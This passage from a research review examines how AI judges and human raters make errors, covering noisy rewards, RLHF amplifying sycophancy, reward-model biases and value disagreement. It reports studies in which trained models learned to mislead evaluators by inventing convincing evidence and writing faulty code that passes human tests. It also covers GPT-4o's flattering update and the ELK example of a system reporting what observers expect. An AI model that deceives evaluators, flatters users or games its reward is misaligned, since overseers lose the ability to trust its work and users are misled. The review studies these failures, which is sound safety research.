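The sharpest dispute is over wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models could learn from entirely wrong answers. They found that at least 16 per cent of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed those and trained a model on the rest. It was 8 to 10 per cent less accurate on maths tests than a model trained on correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

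They found a similar loss from real human errors. Two of the researchers checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help.

The conflict with the more optimistic studies is smaller than it looks. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors tended to cancel, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong maths answers also came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce, and the model earned far higher rewards from them than from the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies in much the same way, by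 distinguishing random flips from labels that repeat the model's own errors.

Some findings conflict even when the errors are random. One study in the review found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In another, a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, although the $1-2\eta$ formula predicts only slower learning. Limits on training time and details of the training method probably explain part of this. The formula describes the average signal, and a training run can become unstable before the noise averages out.

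Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen maths model improved by 21 points when its rewards were completely random. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so the Qwen model probably learned nothing from the rewards. One explanation is that it had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reproduce the rest more than half the time, compared with about 4 per cent for a Llama model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that the effect depends on the training questions, and that random rewards on a broad range of them caused a severe loss of ability. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, which is a good reason to be cautious about any exact figure for how much noise training can tolerate.

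### How random an AI judge's errors are

An AI judge's errors may be much less random than those of a group of people with the same accuracy. Im's judge of customer-service transcripts contradicted the database check about 44 per cent of the time, but it almost always repeated its verdicts. If each verdict had the same small chance of flipping, random variation would account for only about one of those 44 percentage points. The rest could still be unrelated mistakes on individual transcripts, but a model could learn a pattern such as a habit of passing polite conversations.

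Another study that Gupta and Joshi review provides the best evidence on how accurate a real judge needs to be. Judges that were right at most 81 per cent of the time left the model worse than before training, while those that were right at least 92 per cent of the time improved it. By contrast, models in other experiments learned well when 30 or 40 per cent of their rewards were randomly wrong. The studies used different models and tasks, so 81 and 92 are not general thresholds. Still, an AI judge that is as accurate as a typical rater could easily train a model less well than a group of such raters would.

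A team can't tell which kind of errors it has from the rewards alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run doesn't help detect bad answers that the checker accepted. The team needs correct labels for at least some answers, and it should examine each kind of answer separately. About 30 checked answers of one kind are normally enough to distinguish an error rate of 25 per cent from one of 75 per cent. The team also has to keep checking during training, because the model can learn to produce a kind of answer that was rare when the team tested the judge.

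## Whether an AI overseer inherits systematic human errors

Random errors by human raters mostly slow a model's learning, but the model learns the errors that raters share. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model trained on their choices will give such answers higher scores. A model trained against that reward model will then learn to agree more, even with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

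### How a small bias grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the steps mathematically. They consider a user who states a false belief, and compare answers that endorse it with answers that correct it. Their measure of the raters' bias is an average over such pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{raters prefer the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{raters prefer the correction})}$$

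If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly and there is plenty of data, the reward model will score agreeing answers $B$ points higher on average. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections score $B$ points lower, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by $e^{\beta B}$.

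Suppose raters only slightly prefer agreement, picking the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, which makes $B$ about 0.2. A model that starts out endorsing 20 per cent of false beliefs would then endorse 41 per cent at $\beta = 5$, 65 per cent at $\beta = 10$ and 93 per cent at $\beta = 20$.

This doesn't always happen. Training can't amplify a false belief that the model never endorses to begin with. Raters' strong objections to some agreeing answers can also outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time on nine pairs in ten, but reject it 99 per cent of the time on the tenth, $B$ is negative and gentle training makes the model agree less.

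Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

### Confidence, agreement and length

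Confident writing makes factual errors harder for raters to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer in different styles and asked crowd workers to mark any answer with a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked some of the answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
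|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the differences between styles in their column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns for confident answers is far too large to be due to chance. The crowd workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found these errors. Confident answers also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (the correlation was 0.68), and developers train on ratings of this kind.

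Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and the researchers worked out which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the bias is mild, about the same size as in the example above.

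The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer confirming the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model, although training a model against a reward model is a similar kind of search.

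More recent work suggests that the bias towards agreement depends heavily on who does the rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Across all claims, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points in two datasets and by only 1.5 in a third. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The datasets differed in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

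Raters also like longer answers. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for another possible source of bias, the rater's own state while rating.

### Biases that the overseer exaggerates

An overseer can become more biased than the people it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions were rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

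The study's four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. People preferred the longer version of an answer in 33.7 per cent of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 60.1 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 per cent. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did. The study also tested three general models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They preferred the more flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

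The gaps in preference are better evidence of exaggeration than the 39.4 per cent figure, because the human votes were noisy. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Three people voting at random would score about 75 per cent, and the annotators scored 72 per cent on length and 74 per cent on flattery. Even an excellent reward model would often contradict majorities this unstable. But people favoured the longer answer in only a third of the pairs, whereas random voting would have favoured it in about half.

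The training data suggest how the exaggeration arises. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. In the controlled pairs, people rejected the version with more jargon about four times in five. A plausible explanation is that the training answers with jargon were often better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. The raters may have made no mistake at all. (Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, which could also explain some of the difference.)

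Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the worse answer contained more of the unwanted feature. This reduced conflict with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and halved the average gap between human and model preferences. Results improved most for jargon and vagueness, but conflict over lists and flattery rose slightly. The method also requires someone to identify the bias first.

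### Training a model to convince its evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this process affects real evaluators. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they first watched people check programs and found that the checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

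The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they approved.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
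| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. With the first reading reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the evaluators don't seem to have become careless.

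The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

The researchers repeated the training with the true reward, which a model earned only by choosing the correct answer or passing every official test. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests the models learned to mislead people mainly because the reward had the same weaknesses as the people.

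The two-test reward looked nearly good enough by the typical human standard. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, while people's verdicts correlated with each other's at 0.63. The full set of official tests was the more accurate overseer, but its verdicts correlated with people's at only 0.49. A team that chose whichever overseer agreed more with people would have picked the two-test reward, which trained the model to write convincing but faulty programs.

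The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date. A stronger model might gain more real skill from the same reward, but it might also be more persuasive. The problem could also be hard to detect afterwards. One detection method did little better than guessing on the programs in this study, although it had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

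### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

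OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and since several things changed at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called that decision wrong. This modestly favours the best human standard, because the experts noticed something that the users' ratings didn't show. But none of the experts explicitly identified it as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI has since promised to add one and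 to give testers' impressions more weight.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. In a later controlled test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question made inappropriate agreement more common in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. They tested the models as assistants, so it remains unclear whether an AI judge that read the same profile would also become more lenient.

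### Why more ratings can't separate errors from values

A team can't work out which ratings were mistakes from the ratings alone. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two answers 60 per cent of the time. They may want accurate answers and mistake confidence for accuracy, or they may just like confident answers. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more comparisons would not show which is right.

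In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. Even then, working out what the person wants would require a theory of how people make mistakes, which the record doesn't contain. Perfect predictions of someone's decisions include the bad ones, but don't show which are bad or how to decide better than that person.

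Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a more formal version of the argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour $\pi$ as the result of a goal $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns goals into actions:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

Very different pairs of goal and planner can produce the same behaviour. A person who pursues $R$ perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal, $-R$, and always does whatever serves it worst. The same behaviour could also come from a person with no goal at all, whose planner is just a list of their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd pairs like these are about as simple as any explanation can be. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, therefore can't be relied on to find the right pair.

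Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities, but people may not know which to make. Filan (2020) notes that one could program in exactly how people fall short of their goals, but that nobody knows exactly how they do. The remark introduces an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah about learning people's goals and shortcomings together.

Verified answers help identify some rater errors. If raters were supposed to pick the more accurate answer and picked one with false claims, they made a mistake. Even then, someone has to specify that accuracy was the aim, because the ratings don't establish it. There may be nothing to verify when raters judge how long an answer should be or how bluntly it should correct someone.

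In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a related problem, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. People judge from camera footage whether the diamond is still there, and they train the system to answer questions about it. The system could learn to report what has really happened, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the footage would say. Both methods give the same answers when people judge correctly. But if a thief tampers with the camera to hide a theft, a system using the second method will report that the diamond is safe. That system will also score higher in training than a truthful one whenever the labels contain human mistakes, because it reproduces them. Training an overseer to match human ratings similarly rewards it for reproducing the raters' mistakes.

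### Whether experts and slower review would help

Careful checking by knowledgeable people reduces some of these errors. In the confident answers, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors about eleven times as often as their crowd workers did, but the study can't show whether the researchers knew more or tried harder. More time probably helps too. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, although they also weren't shown misleading arguments.

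But better ratings at the start of training may not be enough. Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the reading task. One came from people who were told to do their best and had no time limit, and the other came from Chatbot Arena votes, which people often cast quickly. False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points with both. The reward models may have added errors, so this result doesn't show that careful raters are as easy to fool as casual ones. The study also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, which would be a useful next experiment.

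Experts are likely to make the same errors as other people when those errors come from how a team sets up the job. The programming students knew Python, but with ten minutes per program they relied on a few tests. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that unclear instructions can lead annotators to judge a slightly different task from the one intended. More qualified annotators would be working from the same unclear instructions.

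Expert raters also wouldn't prevent the kind of error that Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon. If the best answers to technical questions contain technical terms, even perfect ratings will favour answers with those terms, and a reward model could learn to reward the terms themselves. A team would have to check the reward model as well as the raters.

Some cheaper changes may do as much as hiring experts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but the large gap on Chatbot Arena for invalid moral claims fits. Asking raters to look for specific errors also helps. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who first checked an answer against a list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more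 closely.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Replacing human raters with an AI judge that follows written principles might reduce the effect of their biases, though perhaps not eliminate it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. There is also some direct evidence for it. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model's choices became consistently less sycophantic.

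The unmodified reward model still fell far short of an ideal judge. The researchers sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and had different judges pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's pick was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25 per cent.

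Written principles can also introduce biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but some of the guides rewarded it. The guide for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained copies of a small Llama model, each against an AI judge using one of these guides, and compared them with copies trained on guides that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases and the second in 36.9. Copies trained against a judge with neutral instructions did so in 37.9 per cent. The gap between the first two groups was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended, having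 risen from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and almost 3 at step 1,000.

The researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant principle can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens. A team can at least read a scoring guide and delete a bad line, which is much harder to do with a bias spread across thousands of ratings.

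Once a team knows about a bias, it can also subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the 55 per cent example, it would be about 0.2 points, exactly cancelling the reward model's bias. But the team needs an automatic detector of agreement, which will have weaknesses too. A model trained against it could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that support the user's view.

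## Whose judgement counts when there is no correct answer

A preference that raters share can be an error only if a better answer exists. There is a better answer when raters overlook a false claim, but it is less clear that there is one when they find a joke offensive, a risk acceptable or a reply too blunt. Suppose ten people read a remark about a minority group. The two who belong to the group find it harmful, and the other eight find it harmless. They may still disagree after thinking hard about it, and no qualification settles which of them is the best judge.

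Many ratings mix questions of fact and value. If someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to combine, a chemist can judge better than most people whether the answer is accurate and how harmful the fumes would be. But a rater also has to decide whether the benefit to the people the answer would protect outweighs the risk that a few others might misuse it, and knowing chemistry doesn't settle that. The best human standard makes sense for the factual questions, but ordinary people have a claim to a say in the value judgement, since they will live with the result.

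Some apparent disagreements about values arise because annotators interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A team can deal with this by asking about each quality separately, but it still has to decide what to do about the disagreement that remains.

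### People as the source of human values

In a December 2024 post about the project behind the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. They thought it unlikely that a model could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them, even if it can check facts better than people do.

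A commenter named Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. He said people might prefer an AI's answer to their own, which would be a paradox if people were always right. He also expected AI to become good at predicting how people would respond to new situations.

The authors replied that they meant that an action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. They did not mean that randomly chosen people always describe their values correctly, since time pressure or poor incentives can cause mistakes. They conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, and that calling people the source of information about human values would have been clearer. They also wanted better ways of getting that information than quick preference ratings. For example, selected people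 could deliberate over a series of questions, an AI could draft principles from their answers, and the people could then criticise the draft while the AI pointed out inconsistencies.

Charlie agreed that people are the source, but he thought the plan to make them more accurate would fail. People's conclusions depend on arbitrary things, such as what they have read and how someone frames an argument, and snap judgements may be an important part of being human. He preferred to have AI learn a notion of values that holds up despite this inconsistency. He also argued that if an AI could predict what a committee of reviewers would decide, the committee would not need to meet. The authors asked how anyone would know the predictions were right without checking them against people, whose values also change over time.

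The authors seem right about checking, but their definition excludes only actions that nobody would endorse. Each verdict on the remark has support from some of the ten raters, so both pass. Charlie's proposal also leaves the main question open. Before an AI can predict a committee's decision, somebody has to choose who sits on it and how long they have to think.

### Considered judgement and first reactions

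One way to define "best human" for questions of value is to ask what people would think under better conditions. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a better-informed version of yourself advises you. His example is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. If he understood his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead.

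This is a good argument for giving raters relevant facts and time to think. One of the eight might change her mind on learning that people have long used the remark as an insult. But different raters can have different qualities of the ideal observer. The two group members probably know more about how such remarks affect people, while the other eight have less at stake and may find it easier to be impartial.

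Nobody can collect ratings from an ideal observer, and anyone trying to approximate one has to choose what to tell people and in what order. In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty for views like Railton's, arguing that no one could take in all the different lives open to them from a single point of view. Another problem is that some people may give way to a confident colleague during discussion.

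### Dropping inconsistent raters

A more practical idea is to keep only the raters whose judgements are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found unstable raters in two datasets of human ratings. One rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

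They then tested what happens without the most inconsistent annotators, using a dataset called PluriHarms in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They reported that dropping the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. (If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.)

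It matters how the researchers measured inconsistency here, because annotators in this dataset did not rate the same prompt twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

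A low ratio means the annotator gave similar scores to every prompt on a theme, but those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator gives five self-harm prompts scores of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because they range from a plea for help to a request for a method. Another gives them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. If random sets of ratings have a variance of 1,000 for both people, the first has a ratio of about 1 and the second 0.01. The filter would be more likely to remove the first annotator, even though she may well be the more careful judge.

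This could also help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Someone who gives a high score to everything on a sensitive subject will look both strict and consistent.

The 18.6 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. In the paper's simulation, which used random groups of five annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. It also gives no figure for a random half, though letting only a random half vote would presumably reverse some close verdicts too.

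The filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, because race, sex, age, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the inconsistency. But it would disproportionately remove people who consider the prompts less harmful, and nothing in the data shows that they are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

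Removing someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 seems much easier to defend, since those scores can't all express one opinion. The paper recommends repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. A filter based on these repeats would be fairer to people with unusual but stable views, though a team should still check whether the people it removes tend to share the same views.

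### Choosing a jury

Majority voting can improve accuracy when raters make independent mistakes about a fact, but on a question of value it can mean that the larger group always wins. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers openly choose whose views a model follows. The system it describes learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings, and repeats this with 100 juries before giving the median result. Because it models individuals, it can also show how much the members of a group disagree.

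The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design 12-person juries for judging toxic comments, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, whose annotators were 74 per cent White, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. On average, the juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 13.6 per cent of comments. Those comments tended to be more contested. Pairs of annotators disagreed about them 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the rest.

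The study could not show that the new verdicts were better, because it had no correct answer to compare them with. The choice of jurors largely determines the result, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the make-up of each jury so that the people it affects can challenge it. An ordinary majority vote has the same problem less visibly, since its jury is whoever happened to sign up for the rating work.

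The alternative annotator test, which rewards a judge for agreeing with the majority, needs similar changes for questions like these. Calderon and colleagues point out that in work on hate speech, often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices the offensive content. They suggest giving more weight to items that a single annotator flags, giving more weight to sensitive or minority annotators, or giving more credit for matching a hate-speech label. All three require the team to decide beforehand whose objections should count for more.

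### Predicting what a group thinks

A team may want a group's view but be unable to recruit enough of its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined when a language model can stand in for them. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 American crowd workers from the group in question, such as women. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of that group would find each comment toxic, without seeing the ratings.

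A single estimate from a model was more accurate than a single person's estimate for men, women and non-binary people. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of direct ratings from three to five women.

This is partly because one person's yes or no says little about a whole group. Suppose a share $p$ of the group finds a comment toxic, and a team asks $n$ randomly chosen members. A model's estimate will have a smaller average squared error than theirs if

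$$b^2 + v < \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $b$ is the model's bias and $v$ is the variance of its estimates. If 30 per cent of the group finds the comment toxic, a model that is always 20 points off has a squared error of 0.04. Five members have an expected squared error of 0.042 and six have 0.035, so even this rather poor model narrowly beats five people. To beat 50 people, it would have to be within about 6.5 points.

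Amin and colleagues conclude that models are likely to do better than human annotators when the group is broad, when the team can afford only a few ratings, or when the available raters come from outside the group. People are likely to do better when the group is small or very specific. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the model they tested made steadily larger errors as the groups became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently.

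Changing the model reversed some of the comparisons with people. Letting a model reason at length sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's reaction. The study covers only toxicity and chat safety, and its authors warn against extending the results to politics or moral questions without new tests.

These results give some support to Charlie's view that AI can predict human judgements. They also support the reply by Bridgers and colleagues, because the researchers needed dozens of real people per comment to check the predictions. Even a perfect prediction that 20 per cent of a group would object doesn't settle whether 20 per cent is enough to act on. Amin and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes decisions the people affected should take part themselves, even if a model could predict their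 answers more accurately.

### Public input on the rules

Developers can also ask the public about general rules, which an AI judge then applies to individual cases. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Software then used the voting patterns to identify two groups with different opinions.

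The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each opinion group $g$ would agree with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Group-aware consensus scores a statement by multiplying the levels of support it has in each group. Suppose there are two groups, and one makes up 70 per cent of the participants. A statement that 95 per cent of this group and 30 per cent of the other support has about 76 per cent support overall but scores only 0.29. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite being less popular overall. The cut-off for the final list was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 per cent support in each group if both support the statement equally.

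The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The first showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and maths. That suggests public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, though it doesn't show that the public's principles were the right ones.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly answers this, since either of the two opinion groups could block a statement. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not block one. The two people who objected to the remark could easily end up in a large group that mostly disagrees with them.

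OpenAI instead compared its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the rules. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

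OpenAI used the results to propose changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so they did not weigh, for example, a wish for fewer limits on erotica against the safety of children. OpenAI also did not ask them to approve the final proposals. The public therefore only advised OpenAI, which may be reasonable for a first experiment with 1,000 people who could all read English.

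### Ten people and one remark

The ten raters show how much depends on the choice of standard. The jury in the table has seven members of the group and five other people, and each juror votes the same way as the raters from their own side.

| Standard | Verdict on the remark |
|---|---|
| Typical human | Harmless, as eight raters in ten would say |
| Best human | Depends on who counts as best |
| Majority vote | Harmless, by 8 to 2 |
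| Vote that counts each group member five times | Harmful, by 10 to 8 |
| Jury with seven seats for the group | Harmful, by 7 to 5 |
| Group-aware consensus | Neither, because each verdict scores 0 |
| Verified answer | None exists |

Agreement figures would hide the problem. Two raters picked at random agree about 64 per cent of the time, while an AI judge that calls the remark harmless agrees with 80 per cent of the raters. The AI judge would seem to do better than a human rater, even if it sided against the targeted group in every case like this.

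The team could find out whether people commonly use the remark as an insult, and ask the two objectors what the other eight had missed. It also needs to hear from more members of the group, because two people are weak evidence of what the group thinks. Even if only half the group found the remark harmful, two randomly chosen members would both object a quarter of the time. If the team asked 50 members, it would know the share to within about 14 percentage points. Even with these facts, it would have to decide how large a share is enough to call the remark harmful, and that should probably depend on whether the overseer will delete the remark or only attach a warning.

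## Standards chosen in exam marking, medical screening and driving

Testing companies, hospitals and governments had to choose human benchmarks for machines well before AI judges became common. They chose different benchmarks, partly because only some of them could later check which judgments were correct.

### Essay scoring and the second marker

Software that scores essays usually learns to predict the mark a person would give. In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer proposed thresholds for accepting such software, and testing companies still use them widely, according to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. The thresholds rely on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

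$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two sets of marks}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

A gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. The software has to meet three conditions:

- Its weighted kappa or correlation with human marks is at least 0.70.
- That figure is less than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers.
- Its average mark is less than 0.15 standard deviations from the human average.

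The comparison with two human markers is a typical human standard with an allowance, much like the alternative annotator test. If two markers agree at 0.85, the software needs more than 0.75. The minimum of 0.70 stops a team from passing poor software by comparing it with poor markers. If the markers agree at only 0.60, software that also reaches 0.60 still fails.

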